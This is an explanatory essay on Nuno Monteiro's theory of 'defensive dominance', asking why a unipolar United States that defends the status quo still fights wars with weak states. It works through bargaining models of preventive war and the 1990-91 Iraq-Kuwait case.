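# Defensive dominance: why a superpower that enforces the status quo still ends up at war

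## What it means to defend the status quo from a position of dominance

Defensive dominance is a grand strategy, meaning a set of foreign-policy goals plus the military posture that serves them. A state follows it when it has no military equal and uses that advantage to keep borders, alliances and the distribution of power as they are. The political scientist Nuno Monteiro named the strategy in *Unrest Assured* (2011), where he asked why the United States was at war for more than half of the two decades after the collapse of the only rival that could match it. Roughly, his answer was that even a dominant state that only wants to preserve the status quo gives some weak states reason to resist it. Whether that answer holds up depends a good deal on how he uses a few ordinary words.

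### Polarity and the ranks of states

Scholars of international relations call the number of great powers in an international system its polarity. A multipolar system has three or more, a bipolar system has two, and a unipolar system has one, called the "unipole". Monteiro classifies the world as multipolar from 1816, when his data begin, to 1945, bipolar during the Cold War, and unipolar from 1990.

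A unipole is less than an empire because other states stay legally independent and it cannot control them all. If it could dictate how every other state behaved abroad, Monteiro would call it a hegemon, and his theory would no longer apply. He also thinks unipolarity is very new, and finds a state with no counterpart of any kind only after the Cold War. Napoleon's France was a potential master of the European continent but no match for the Royal Navy, and the United States of the late 1940s faced a Soviet army with unquestioned superiority on the Eurasian landmass.

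Monteiro's later book, *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), counts a state as a great power only if it can sustain long political and military operations around the globe, far outside its own region. Victorian Britain tried to keep a navy as strong as the next two combined. When Monteiro wrote, eighteen countries had ocean-going war fleets, and the American fleet was larger than the other seventeen together. The United States stationed more than 200,000 military personnel abroad, in over 140 countries, and its spending on military research alone was about 80 percent of China's total defence spending.

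All other states lack the unipole's reach, and Monteiro divides them into major powers and the rest, which are minor powers. A major power has "a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out defensive war" against any attacker, including the unipole. In practice this means having nuclear weapons, and in 2011 he listed China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United Kingdom as major powers.

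This ranking puts North Korea in the same category as China, and Japan in the same category as the Pacific island of Niue, whose economy is six orders of magnitude smaller. Monteiro accepts these odd pairings because he wants the ranking to capture only whether a state's government could survive if the unipole turned on it. Wealth does not settle that question, and neither does friendship with the unipole, which can end. A state can also change rank, as North Korea did when it built a nuclear bomb.

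Scholars disagree about whether the world is still unipolar. In *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023), the political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued that the world is not multipolar because no third country comes close to the United States and China. Joshua Shifrinson, replying to them, agreed that the United States was still the most powerful country but called unipolarity "an artifact of the past". Even Brooks and Wohlforth have elsewhere judged the concept of unipolarity "totally inadequate" for tracking how the American position has changed since 1991, partly because it has no place for a country like China, which they put in a class by itself. Monteiro's theory therefore applies most safely to the two decades after 1990, when most of his cases occurred.

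### The status quo and three ways of treating it

"Status quo" usually means little more than "how things are". Monteiro gives it three components:

- territorial arrangements, or who holds which land;
- international alignments, or who sides with whom;
- the global distribution of power.

A government can change any one of these without changing the others. It can annex a neighbour, switch patrons without moving a border, or build a nuclear arsenal on its own soil while keeping every alliance treaty it has signed.

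That last case shows how broad the definition is. Most people would call a state defensive if it reacted only to invasions. A unipole that defends Monteiro's whole status quo must also object when a weak state arms itself at home, because arming shifts the distribution of power. The weak state may see nothing aggressive in arming itself, and it may well be right.

Defensive dominance is a military strategy only, though the 2011 article leaves this ambiguous. It describes the unipole as "freezing" the global distribution of power, which sounds as if the unipole should hold back other countries' economies too. The 2014 book, *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, is clearer. In a summary of the book, Monteiro (2013) explains that grand strategy has a military side and an economic side, and that the unipole chooses separately on each. It can therefore combine defensive dominance with either containing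 or accommodating other countries' economic growth. Monteiro recommends that the United States accommodate it, a combination he calls "defensive accommodation", and accepts that this could let another country's economy overtake the American one. He thinks defensive dominance was the best military strategy available to Washington, despite the frequent small wars that he thinks came with it.

A unipole has three broad strategies toward the status quo. Under defensive dominance, it tries to preserve all three components of the status quo, as the United States did when it drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991. Under offensive dominance, it tries to change at least one of them in its own favour. Monteiro's main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which aimed to install a friendlier government and leave Iraq weaker. Under disengagement, the unipole stops caring about the status quo in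 other regions and lets local states change it if they can. Monteiro's example is American policy in Africa after the withdrawal from Somalia in 1994.

A unipole can follow different strategies in different regions, as the African case suggests. Monteiro describes American strategy between 1990 and 2001 as defensive dominance in every region except Africa. From late 2001 to 2005, he argues, the United States was on the offensive in the Middle East, continued defensive dominance in Europe and East Asia, and remained largely absent from Africa.

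People who follow American policy debates will know a different set of labels, and Monteiro sorts six of them into his three boxes. Isolationism, which limits the use of force to protecting the unipole's own survival and territory, is the only one he files under disengagement. Primacy (the regular use of force to advance the unipole's interests) and global empire go under offensive dominance. The remaining three all count as defensive dominance:

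- offshore balancing, in which the unipole makes no standing commitments abroad but intervenes to stop a peer competitor from rising;
- selective engagement, in which it intervenes in conflicts in regions of strategic interest;
- collective security, in which it works through international institutions that manage security jointly.

Defensive dominance includes both offshore balancing, which would bring most of the troops home, and collective security, which would put them under some kind of joint authority. Monteiro groups these strategies despite their differences because each protects the unipole's existing position. He argues that disengagement keeps the unipole out of wars only if it completely leaves every region beyond its own, giving up alliances and security guarantees and recalling its forward-deployed troops. He treats anything less as a selective form of defensive dominance. By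 that standard, the American absence from Africa in the 1990s does not test the effects of disengagement, and Monteiro acknowledges that the historical record contains no such test.

### What people expected in the 1990s

Hardly anyone had thought about unipolarity before it arrived, and most of the first writers to discuss it expected it to end. Charles Krauthammer, a newspaper columnist, named the period in a September 1990 lecture, later printed as "The Unipolar Moment". He saw no immediate rival to the United States, but thought that in "perhaps another generation or so" there would be great powers equal to it. Academic realists, who explain world politics mainly by the distribution of power, expected unipolarity to end sooner. Kenneth Waltz, the most influential of them, held that great concentrations of power provoke other states to restore a balance, and he expected new great powers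 to emerge soon. The candidates included Japan, Germany, a recovered Russia, China, India and a united Europe.

Policymakers in Washington disagreed about what to do in the meantime. One camp wanted to bring the troops home because there was no longer anyone to contain. Another wanted to consolidate American reach while no one could prevent it. The most famous statement of the second view was a document that became public before its drafters intended.

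The Defense Planning Guidance is a classified Pentagon paper that sets goals and spending priorities for the armed forces. On 18 February 1992 Dale Vesser, a retired general in the Pentagon's policy office, sent round the department a draft titled *FY 94-99 Defense Planning Guidance Sections for Comment*. A recipient gave it to the *New York Times*, which put it on the front page on 8 March. Its first objective, according to the text reprinted in MERIP's *One World, No Rivals* (1992), was "to prevent the reemergence of a new rival" on the scale of the Soviet Union. To that end the United States would stop any hostile power from dominating a region rich enough to support a global challenger. The draft listed four such regions: Western Europe, East Asia, the former Soviet Union and Southwest Asia.

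The draft's method was mostly reassurance. Washington should use its leadership to persuade potential competitors that they did not need a larger role to protect their legitimate interests, and should take enough account of the advanced industrial countries that they would not want to overturn the existing order. The underlying, harder aim was to deter potential competitors "from even aspiring to a larger regional or global role". A second objective dealt with regional conflicts. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported the day after the leak that the drafters rejected the role of world policeman, yet assumed that Washington would arbitrate developments everywhere.

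According to the National Security Archive's *Prevent the Reemergence of a New Rival* (2008), a collection of the declassified drafts, White House and State Department officials called the paper "dumb", Senator Joseph Biden attacked its vision of a "Pax Americana", and some analysts warned that its tone might prompt other countries to arm. The drafters then softened the wording, changing "rival" to "hostile power" and "preeminent responsibility" to "U.S. leadership". The journalist James Mann, who later wrote a history of the officials involved, thought most of the original ideas survived the edit. Dick Cheney, the Secretary of Defense, issued the result in January 1993 as the Regional Defense Strategy.

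This document is hard to place in Monteiro's scheme. The historian Hal Brands, in *Choosing Primacy* (2018), reads it as a blueprint to "maintain and extend" American supremacy, and Monteiro classes primacy as a strategy of offensive dominance. Maintaining supremacy by preventing a new rival is defensive, because it preserves the distribution of power. But the drafters also wanted to bring the new democracies of the former Soviet bloc into the American-led system, which changes alignments in the unipole's favour. Monteiro's definition makes no exception for changes that the other side welcomes. I think this is a weakness in his coding of the 1990s, at least for Europe, where he has the United States simply defending the status quo.

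### The argument for a unipolar peace

By the end of the decade no challenger had appeared. Wohlforth, in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), argued that none was likely to for a long time, and that this was good news for peace. The argument became the standard view, and it is a strong one. Reconstructed from the passages that Monteiro quotes, it goes like this:

1. The American lead is too large to close soon. For many decades no state will be able to take on the United States in any of the underlying elements of power.
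2. Any policy that depends on beating the United States, in a war or a long rivalry, will therefore fail, and other governments can see this in advance. The struggle to lead the system, which caused so much conflict in earlier periods, never starts.
3. Building up arms or alliances against the United States (balancing) costs more than siding with it (bandwagoning), so second-tier states side with it.
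4. The United States has both the means and the motive to maintain security institutions that ease local conflicts, so the other leading states have less need to arm against each other.
5. If a local quarrel breaks out anyway, the unipole can settle it. Once it picks a side, "there can be little doubt about which party will prevail."

Suppose two neighbours both claim a province and each believes it would win a war. If the United States then backs one of them, the other no longer has any reason to expect victory, and a bad settlement looks better than certain defeat. The United States may therefore prevent the war without fighting.

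Wohlforth also answered realists who pointed out that dominant states had always provoked coalitions. He argued that those coalitions formed against countries in the middle of a continent, such as France, Germany and the Soviet Union, whose neighbours felt the danger directly, while the United States has an ocean on either side. Alliances are also much worse than a single state at producing and using power.

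Wohlforth limited his claim to two problems, rivalry for leadership of the system and balancing among the major powers. He did not claim that all war would end, and he said the argument had less force for disputes between regional powers, or between a second-tier state and a weak one with no close ties to Washington. Monteiro agrees with him about the two problems. War between great powers is impossible when there is only one, and neither man expects a major power to start a war with the unipole.

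The argument depends not only on a lopsided distribution of power but also on how the unipole behaves. A disengaged unipole does not maintain security institutions or take sides in distant border disputes, so the fourth and fifth steps fail. Wohlforth partly acknowledged this in 1999, when he named American failure to stay involved as the principal threat to the system. In his *Review of Unrest Assured* (2012), he conceded that the size of the American lead could not by itself explain why major powers fought so little, and that the explanation also had to include the unipole's choice to provide security in core regions.

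Offensive dominance undermines a different part of the case for a unipolar peace. Siding with the strongest state is attractive to a weak state if it will be left roughly as it is. If the strongest state is replacing governments and redrawing alignments, a weak state could meet every demand and still become a target. The case for a unipolar peace therefore assumes defensive dominance, in which the unipole stays engaged and wants nothing changed.

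Monteiro agrees that wars between major powers are unlikely under such a unipole. He disputes the third step, which assumes that resisting would do every state too much harm to be worthwhile. A nuclear-armed state can side with the unipole at little risk because it will survive even if the unipole later turns against it. A minor power lacks that protection, and if the unipole has also allied with that country's worst enemy, going along may not look less harmful than resisting.

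## Why enforcing the status quo provokes resistance

Most weak states go along with a unipole, and Monteiro expects nearly every government to do so. He calls this "accommodating" rather than "bandwagoning" because a state can accept the unipole's preferences without actively courting it. A state that accommodates gives up some freedom in foreign policy but avoids a fight with a far stronger opponent. A minor power that accommodates still has no protection if the unipole later turns on it, so a few may decide they are better off resisting.

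Much of this resistance comes from doubt about what the unipole will want later. No government can be sure of another's intentions, but Monteiro gives two reasons why this doubt grows when there is only one great power. Hardly anything constrains the unipole, so its restraint today is weak evidence about its behaviour in ten years. A weak state also cannot hedge by allying with another great power, because there isn't one. The American turn to offensive dominance in the Middle East in late 2001 suggests that the worry was reasonable.

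### Who has reason to resist

To preserve the status quo in a distant region, a unipole needs partners there, and those partners have old quarrels with some of their neighbours. When the unipole protects one side in a quarrel, the other side faces a much stronger opponent. It also loses chances to improve its position by joining a regional grouping or building up its strength against its rival. The status quo is then worth less to it. Monteiro draws on research about the "value of peace", which finds that governments that place a low value on the status quo are more willing to take risks.

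His examples are Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 and Egypt and Syria's attack on Israel in 1973. In both cases the attackers knew they were significantly weaker than their targets but attacked anyway because they found the status quo unacceptable. Japan was under an American oil embargo when it attacked. Egypt had lost the Sinai to Israel in 1967, and Syria had lost the Golan Heights.

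These examples support only part of the theory, because neither war took place in a unipolar world. Monteiro's own table lists Japan as a great power until 1945, and Egypt and Syria fought with Soviet weapons and backing. The cases show that a weaker state will sometimes risk war when it finds the status quo intolerable. They provide no evidence about the effect of having no great-power sponsor, which is the part of the argument that is supposed to be specific to unipolarity.

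### Extreme self-help

During the Cold War, a minor power in dispute with one superpower could look to the other for help, and its quarrel then became part of the confrontation between the two. Under unipolarity, a minor power that resists the superpower can turn only to major powers, which make poor sponsors because they are already safe and have little to gain by opposing it. Even a willing major power could do little for a client on another continent, because its forces cannot reach that far.

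Monteiro calls the resulting position "extreme self-help". A state is in it when four things are true:

- no authority stands above states to protect it;
- it cannot be certain of other states' intentions;
- it is too weak to deter a great power;
- no great power is available to join it in resisting.

Every state has to live without a world government and without knowing what others intend, and weak states have never been able to deter great powers. Unipolarity adds the missing sponsor. (Michael Beckley, a political scientist, doubts that this adds much, since great powers clashed with weak states throughout the Cold War too.)

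A state in this position can still balance internally, by building up its own arms, or test how much change the unipole will tolerate. Monteiro thinks either course can end in war.

### Arming, and the war to prevent it

A recalcitrant minor power will strengthen its conventional defences and look for asymmetric tactics, which are ways to hurt a stronger army without matching its strength. If it can, it will also try to build nuclear weapons that could survive an attack. In Monteiro's terms, it is trying to become a major power.

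The unipole objects mainly because it would lose leverage. Once a hostile government has a nuclear arsenal, the unipole can no longer credibly threaten to overthrow it, and this is almost impossible to reverse. A new arsenal may also set off a regional arms race, which would force the unipole either to spend more or to accept a smaller lead. Monteiro adds that a hostile major power could start a wider attempt at balancing. The unipole therefore demands that the minor power stop pursuing nuclear weapons. The minor power will probably lose if it refuses and fights, but it is certain to stay defenceless if it gives in. Monteiro concludes that a preventive war is likely.

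That conclusion needs another step, because even a sharp conflict of interest does not explain a war. Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist explanations for war* that fighting brings such losses and risks that, under very broad conditions, both sides would prefer some settlement to war. Suppose the two sides dispute a prize worth 1. The unipole has a 90 percent chance of winning a war, and fighting would lose each side 0.1, whoever wins. War is then worth 0.8 to the unipole and nothing to the minor power. Both would do better under any division that gives the unipole more than 0.8 and leaves the minor power something.

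Fearon found essentially two things that could stop rational governments from reaching such a deal. A government may have private information about its own strength or willingness to fight, and reason to mislead the other side about it. There may also be a commitment problem, where both sides would like a deal but at least one would have reason to break it later.

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell traced several kinds of commitment problem, including preventive war, to large and rapid shifts in the distribution of power. He also argued that disputes over things nobody can divide are commitment problems. This matters for nuclear weapons because a country either has a bomb or does not, which seems to leave no room for compromise. War wastes resources, he reasoned, so both sides would do better to settle such a dispute another way, such as by drawing lots with the same odds as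 the war, but whoever lost the draw would refuse to honour it.

### A two-period model

A small model with two periods shows how a coming shift in power can cause a war that both sides regret.

1. In each period the unipole and the minor power divide a prize worth 1. The second period counts for *d* times as much as the first, so *d* = 1 means that both matter equally.
2. If the unipole fights in the first period, it wins with probability *p*, and the winner takes the prize in both periods. The war costs the unipole *c*. Fighting now is therefore worth *p*(1 + *d*) − *c*.
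3. If the unipole waits, the minor power arms, and the unipole's chance of winning a later war becomes *p′*.
4. An armed minor power makes the offers in the second period. It offers the unipole just enough to make war pointless, which is *p′* − *c*, or nothing at all if that figure is below zero.
5. The most that the minor power can give up in the first period is the whole of that period's prize. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + *d* × max(0, *p′* − *c*), where "max" means the larger of the two numbers.

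The unipole fights if

*p*(1 + *d*) − *c* > 1 + *d* × max(0, *p′* − *c*).

Take *p* = 0.9 and *d* = 1 throughout. The other two numbers then decide the outcome:

| Situation | *c* | *p′* | Fighting now | Waiting, at most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arming changes a lot, no sponsor | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 1.1 | War |
| Arming changes little, no sponsor | 0.1 | 0.85 | 1.7 | 1.75 | Peace |
| Arming changes a lot, sponsor present | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Peace |

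Both sides would do better with a deal than with the war in the top row. If they split both prizes 90 to 10, the unipole would get 1.8 instead of 1.7, and the minor power would get 0.2 instead of 0.2 minus its losses from fighting. But once the minor power has armed, it can keep the peace in the second period by handing over 0.1, so it has no reason to hand over the 0.9 it promised. Powell describes the same problem in general terms. A state facing an opponent that is only temporarily strong has to promise it later concessions to avoid war, and if the shift in power is large and fast enough, the state is certain to want to break those promises. The opponent can foresee this, so it fights while it still has the advantage.

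If the minor power has no sponsor, the unipole in this example goes to war whenever the minor power's arming would push the unipole's chance of victory below 0.8, as a working nuclear weapon would but a few more tanks would not. A sponsor prevents the war if it raises the unipole's cost of fighting above 0.8, which is most of one period's prize. The unipole then tolerates the minor power's arming.

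Monteiro made the argument about sponsors in prose when he answered reviewers of his book in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 3* (2015), by Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues. A state without a protector gains more security from a nuclear weapon, so its promise not to build one is harder to believe. The unipole's promise to hold back is also harder to believe, because it can attack without risking a war against another great power. The model includes the lower cost of war but leaves out the minor power's stronger wish to arm, because it assumes that the minor power will arm if the unipole waits.

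Debs and Monteiro (2014) pointed out in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts in power result from decisions to invest in arms, which a government can choose not to make. If the unipole could see every such decision as it happened, the threat of preventive war would deter the minor power and peace would hold. In their theory, the danger comes from concealment. A government that thinks it can hide a weapons programme may try to finish a bomb before anyone discovers it. Its opponent knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the programme exists.

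This version fits the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 better than the two-period model does. Sanctions after the 1991 war had made Saddam Hussein stop his nuclear programme, and the invaders found no weapons of mass destruction. The United States went to war to prevent a shift in power that was not under way, which cannot happen in a model where both sides know all the numbers. In his reply in Wohlforth and colleagues, Monteiro attributed the decision to Washington's lower tolerance for uncertainty after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

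Iraq also exposes a gap in the evidence for this route to war. In 2015 Monteiro named it as the one major war since the Cold War that the fear of proliferation explained, but he classified American strategy in the Middle East at the time of the war as offensive dominance. His theory also predicted preventive war against an arming minor power under defensive dominance, but as of 2015 there was no clear case of it. North Korea had built a bomb and Iran had expanded its nuclear programme, both against American opposition, and the United States had invaded neither.

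The model also makes war look more attractive by treating victory as final, although the United States beat Iraq in 1991 and fought it again twelve years later. If winning settles less than the unipole hopes, fighting now is worth less than the formula implies. But the model also leaves out a reason to fight. Its unipole loses only in bargaining when it waits, whereas a real one must also pay for the forces that keep the minor power in check, perhaps for decades. Powell treats this expense as a separate cause of war, since a state may attack because it expects permanent deterrence to cost more than an attempt to remove the threat.

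### Small changes and misjudged limits

The other route to war begins when a minor power makes a change that it hopes the unipole will tolerate. It might take a strip of territory, switch its alignment or modestly expand its forces. Monteiro compares this to what the strategist Thomas Schelling called "salami tactics", in which a state takes what it wants in slices, each too small to be worth a war. The minor power does not know how much the unipole will accept. If it goes too far, the unipole demands that it reverse the change, and may go to war if it refuses. Monteiro's leading example is Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990.

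A promise to defend the status quo does little to clear up the uncertainty. A unipole that privately intended to allow small changes would still say it opposed them all, because saying so is easy and might deter challenges. Weak states know this and discount the promise.

Fearon uses the 1904 war between Japan and Russia to show how hard it can be to correct such a mistake in time. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan. Japan's chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. The two estimates add up to well over 100 percent, so at least one was wrong. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew more about its own army's recent reforms. It could not use this knowledge to get a better deal, because the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining how it planned to win might have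 ruined the plan. The Tsar's government believed that Japan would not dare to attack, and it made no real compromise over Korea or Manchuria in the proposals exchanged in 1903.

There is rarely much doubt that a unipole is stronger than a minor power. It is harder to judge whether the unipole cares enough to act, and the minor power is the one likely to be overconfident about that.

More information would have opposite effects on the two routes to war. A minor power that knew exactly what the unipole would tolerate could avoid war by staying just within that limit. But the war in the two-period model happens even though both sides know everything. Powell makes a similar point about Britain before the Second World War. British leaders made concessions to Hitler while they were unsure what he wanted, and became more willing to fight as they became more certain of his aims.

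An initial misjudgement of the unipole's resolve does not fully explain why a government ends up at war. Once the unipole has moved an army into the region and set a deadline, its resolve is much easier to see, so a government that had merely guessed wrong should back down.

### Why a weak state may refuse to back down

A weak state may resist a superpower's demand because it expects that yielding will bring further demands. States usually make coercive threats against much weaker opponents, yet the threats often fail. Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, explains this by weak states' concern that they will gain a reputation for yielding. A government might give up one border district to avoid a war it would lose, but fight for the same district if it expects that giving it up will bring a demand for another. Fearon had earlier used the same reasoning to explain why Finland fought the Soviet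 Union and the Chechens fought Russia. In his account, both chose a war they would probably lose to show that they would be hard to subdue.

In Sechser's argument, a stronger state can avoid war if it understands what its target would lose by yielding. It can then ask for less or offer something in return, and even a government worried about its reputation will accept. The "curse" is that military strength makes the stronger state more likely to underestimate this loss and offer too little. One reason is that a state that expects to win with few losses risks little by guessing wrong, so it has less incentive to find out what its opponent fears.

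His historical case is the 1939 crisis between the Soviet Union and Finland. Moscow demanded Finnish territory near Leningrad and offered a larger area further north in exchange. Finland refused, fought through the winter and lost more land than Moscow had first asked for.

A unipole defending the status quo is badly placed to follow Sechser's advice. If it pays one state to undo a conquest or give up a weapons programme, it teaches other states that a challenge can be profitable. If it scales down its demand, it accepts part of the change it set out to prevent. Its advantage over a conqueror is that it can truthfully say it wants only a return to how things were, but it is hard to get anyone to believe this. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that a threat succeeds only if the target expects both to be punished if it refuses and to be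 left alone if it complies. Great strength makes the punishment more credible, but it weakens the assurance, at least if Monteiro is right that very little constrains a unipole.

In *Coercion, Survival, and War*, Phil Haun argues instead that a weak state resists because the demand itself threatens its survival, whatever may come afterwards. He draws on thirty crises between the United States and weak states since the Second World War. In his account, Washington sometimes makes such demands knowingly, because doing so reduces the diplomatic and political damage from the war that follows. If so, the United States expected some of the refusals, and better assurances would not have prevented those wars.

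Haun and Monteiro therefore disagree about who is responsible for these wars. Monteiro argues that even a very powerful state would prefer concessions to a fight, since war destroys things it could otherwise have gained, and that small states that resist to look tough are equally responsible for the result. That may be true of many crises, but not of one in which the stronger state set its terms so that the weaker one would reject them.

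The Finnish case cannot settle which explanation is right. The land Moscow wanted included part of Finland's defences, and the Soviet terms would have left the country easier to invade, so Finland's leaders had reason to refuse even if they cared nothing for their reputation. Powell treats bargaining over things that affect future bargaining power as another kind of commitment problem, and gives Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967 as examples. Demands that a weak state disarm belong in the same category, because a state that complies is less able to resist the unipole's next demand.

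### How one war affects other states

Monteiro argues that when a unipole fights one recalcitrant minor power, the others see what can happen to a state without a deterrent and try harder to get one. If the war ties down much of the unipole's army, they may also have a better chance of building a deterrent before it can attack them. This would make enforcement partly self-defeating, since each war would increase demand for the weapons the unipole wants to stop other states from getting.

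Such a war can also frighten states into giving up. In his 2015 reply in Wohlforth and colleagues, Monteiro noted that Libya abandoned its nuclear programme soon after the invasion of Iraq, under an implicit threat of military action. He also reports that, only two weeks after the fall of Baghdad, North Korean officials told American officials that they had nuclear weapons. Both decisions followed the same war, so the theory would need to explain why one government armed and the other disarmed. Monteiro attributes North Korea's success to its ability to do great harm to South Korea, an American ally, if war broke out. In the model's terms, North Korea already had a way of raising *c*.

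Monteiro also expects a busy unipole to have less control over conflicts elsewhere. His example is the Kargil War of 1999, when Pakistani forces crossed into the Indian-controlled part of Kashmir while the United States was fighting over Kosovo. The evidence for a link is thin, since Pakistan had begun planning such an operation years before, and Monteiro says only that it was launched after the Kosovo war began, "coincidentally or not".

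### Which states become recalcitrant?

Jeffrey Taliaferro, another political scientist who reviewed Monteiro's book in the discussion by Wohlforth and colleagues, asked why most minor powers are too cautious to resist. The question is difficult for Monteiro's whole argument because, if lacking a nuclear deterrent puts a minor power in extreme self-help, every minor power should be in that position, yet very few resist.

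Part of the answer is that many obedient states do have a great-power sponsor, the unipole itself. Japan and Germany have no nuclear weapons, but the United States has promised to defend them. Monteiro therefore reserves the term "extreme self-help" for states that have already refused to accommodate. This explains why a recalcitrant state is in danger, but leaves open Taliaferro's question of why a government would become recalcitrant if doing so puts it in danger.

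Monteiro replied that he agreed and had no fully developed argument about which minor powers would resist. He did say that when the unipole protects one side in a local rivalry, the other side is more likely to become recalcitrant. He also thought that a regime whose ideology clashed with the unipole's would be harder to win over, but he left ideology out of the theory because it is not part of the distribution of power. He had already acknowledged in the 2011 article that the theory does not predict which states will end up in conflict.

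Monteiro defended the omission by arguing that a simple theory is easier to prove wrong, but in this case simplicity may make it harder. Without an independent way to identify recalcitrant states, an observer can recognise them only once they have resisted, so the theory will seldom meet a counterexample. No Latin American state has built nuclear weapons, for example. In 2011 Monteiro explained that most had accommodated the United States, while the recalcitrant ones, such as Cuba and Venezuela, could not start a programme without inviting an attack. Both explanations are plausible, but together they account for a region where the predicted arming never took place.

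Local rivalry is the more useful guide because anyone can check for it before a crisis starts. North Korea and Iran fit this pattern, since both face rivals under American protection, but Afghanistan under the Taliban had no such rival when the United States attacked it in 2001.

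## Kuwait, 1990 to 1991: reversing a conquest

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990 and soon declared it an Iraqi province. Seven months later, an American-led coalition had driven out the Iraqi army and restored the Kuwaiti government. This war fits the definition of defensive dominance more closely than any other American war since 1990, because the United States fought to reverse a territorial conquest. Monteiro argues that Iraq misjudged what Washington would tolerate, and that unipolarity made the war possible by leaving Iraq without a great-power sponsor. Iraqi records that American forces captured in 2003 cast doubt on the first claim, and the Soviet Union's continued existence during the war complicates the second.

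### Debts, oil and a suspected plot

Iraq came out of its war with Iran (1980 to 1988) with one of the largest armies in the world and no money to keep it. It had more than $35 billion in foreign reserves in 1980 and more than $80 billion in debts in 1988, about twice its yearly output, according to *Iraqi Perspectives Project Phase II: Um Al-Ma'arik (The Mother of All Battles)* (Woods, 2008), a history based on captured Iraqi records. Reconstruction would cost another $230 billion. President Saddam Hussein could not save money by sending soldiers home, because he feared unrest if they found no jobs.

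The Gulf monarchies had lent Iraq much of this money to hold off Iran. Saudi Arabia turned a large part of its loans into gifts, but Kuwait did not. In January 1990 Iraq asked Kuwait's emir to forgive $8 billion and grant $10 billion more, and he refused. Kuwait was also pumping more oil than its quota allowed, which pushed down the price. Saddam reckoned that each dollar off the price of a barrel cost Iraq a billion dollars a year, and Iraq's oil income was then half its pre-war level. The two countries also had an old border dispute over the Rumaila oilfield and islands that command Iraq's narrow outlet to the Gulf.

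These grievances explain why Iraq wanted money from Kuwait. In *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered*, Daniel Chardell (2023) argues that Saddam's interpretation of the end of the Cold War, rather than these grievances, explains the invasion and its timing. In a speech in Amman in February 1990, months before Krauthammer coined the term "unipolar moment", Saddam told other Arab leaders that the United States would dominate the world for about five years, until Japan and a united Europe restored a balance. He expected Washington and Israel to use their advantage in the meantime against the Arabs, especially Iraq.

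Saddam Hussein saw evidence of a plot against Iraq nearly everywhere. The Voice of America, a radio station funded by the American government, broadcast an editorial that listed Iraq among the countries still ruled by secret police. Washington delayed credits for grain, although the actual reason was a quarrel between its own departments over a bank fraud. Iraqi intelligence kept warning of an Israeli air strike like the one that destroyed the Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, and in April 1990 Saddam threatened to burn half of Israel if it attacked. By the summer he had decided that Kuwait was part of the plot and was lowering the oil price to weaken Iraq before an attack.

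American policy was much friendlier than Saddam thought. A presidential directive of October 1989 had confirmed that Washington would keep trading with Iraq and try to bring it into the pro-Western camp. Yet his fear seems to have been real. Israeli military intelligence later told the British ambassador in Tel Aviv that Saddam "really believed" in the plot. This is good evidence for the premise of Monteiro's theory, that weak states doubt a unipole's intentions. It also suggests that the unipole can do little to remove that doubt, since Saddam treated an editorial and a delayed loan as parts of one plan.

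Chardell probably plays down the money too much. Saddam could have believed in the plot and also wanted money. The terms Iraq presented in July 1990 reportedly included $2.4 billion for oil from Rumaila, $12 billion for Kuwait's part in lowering oil prices, cancellation of the war debt and a long lease on an island.

### What Washington said in July

On 15 July Tariq Aziz, Iraq's foreign minister, wrote to the Arab League that Kuwait's behaviour amounted to military aggression. Within days Iraq was moving tens of thousands of troops to the border. American diplomats responded, as they had before, that the United States took no position on the substance of the dispute. A State Department official told the Iraqi ambassador this on 19 July. In a cable of 24 July, the department instructed American embassies to repeat it, but added that it would be "disturbing" if Iraq set oil policy in the Gulf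 by force.

On 25 July Saddam summoned the American ambassador, April Glaspie, who had come to the Foreign Ministry expecting a routine meeting and had no instructions. She repeated the formula. She also asked why the troops were on the border, according to her cable, quoted in Cole's *Glaspie Memo Vindicates Her, Shows Saddam's Thinking* (2011). Her deputy, Joseph Wilson, recalled in ADST's oral history *A Bum Rap for April Glaspie* (2016) that Saddam promised no military action while talks continued. Glaspie sent Washington a hopeful report and left on holiday.

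After the invasion, Iraq released what it called a transcript of the meeting, and critics in Congress and the press accused Glaspie of having given Saddam a "green light". She told a Senate committee that the text was "a fabrication", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Glaspie Says She Warned Hussein on Kuwait Issue*. Her exact words matter less than they once seemed to, because several officials had already given the Iraqis the same formula, and none of them had threatened war either. Wilson added that Congress had made the administration say publicly that it had no legal obligation to defend Kuwait.

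Aziz, who was in the room, denied that there had been any green light. In a May 1991 interview, which the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Envoy Never Gave Green Light to Hussein, Aziz Says*, he said that Iraq had expected an American attack on the morning of the invasion. He had a motive to say so, since it made his president look bold instead of gullible. But he was also giving up a useful excuse that his own government had gone to some trouble to create.

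### Did Saddam expect a response?

In Monteiro's account, Saddam invaded "convinced the United States would not oppose" him. He adds that the uncertainty was real, because American leaders themselves did not know at first whether they would fight for Kuwait. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, reportedly helped persuade President George H. W. Bush to fight. If so, Saddam could not have learned in July what Bush would do in August, even with excellent spies.

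The Iraqi evidence suggests instead that Saddam did not expect the Americans to stay out of his way. In December 1989 he called home his ambassadors from the communist countries to discuss the upheaval there. They concluded that Moscow would sacrifice its friends in the Middle East and that Washington might come to control the Security Council. In April 1990 he told the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat that Iraq was ready to fight America and would bomb its bases in the Gulf. Woods points out that a camera was running and guests were present, so some of this was theatre, but it is still hard to reconcile with a belief that America would not interfere.

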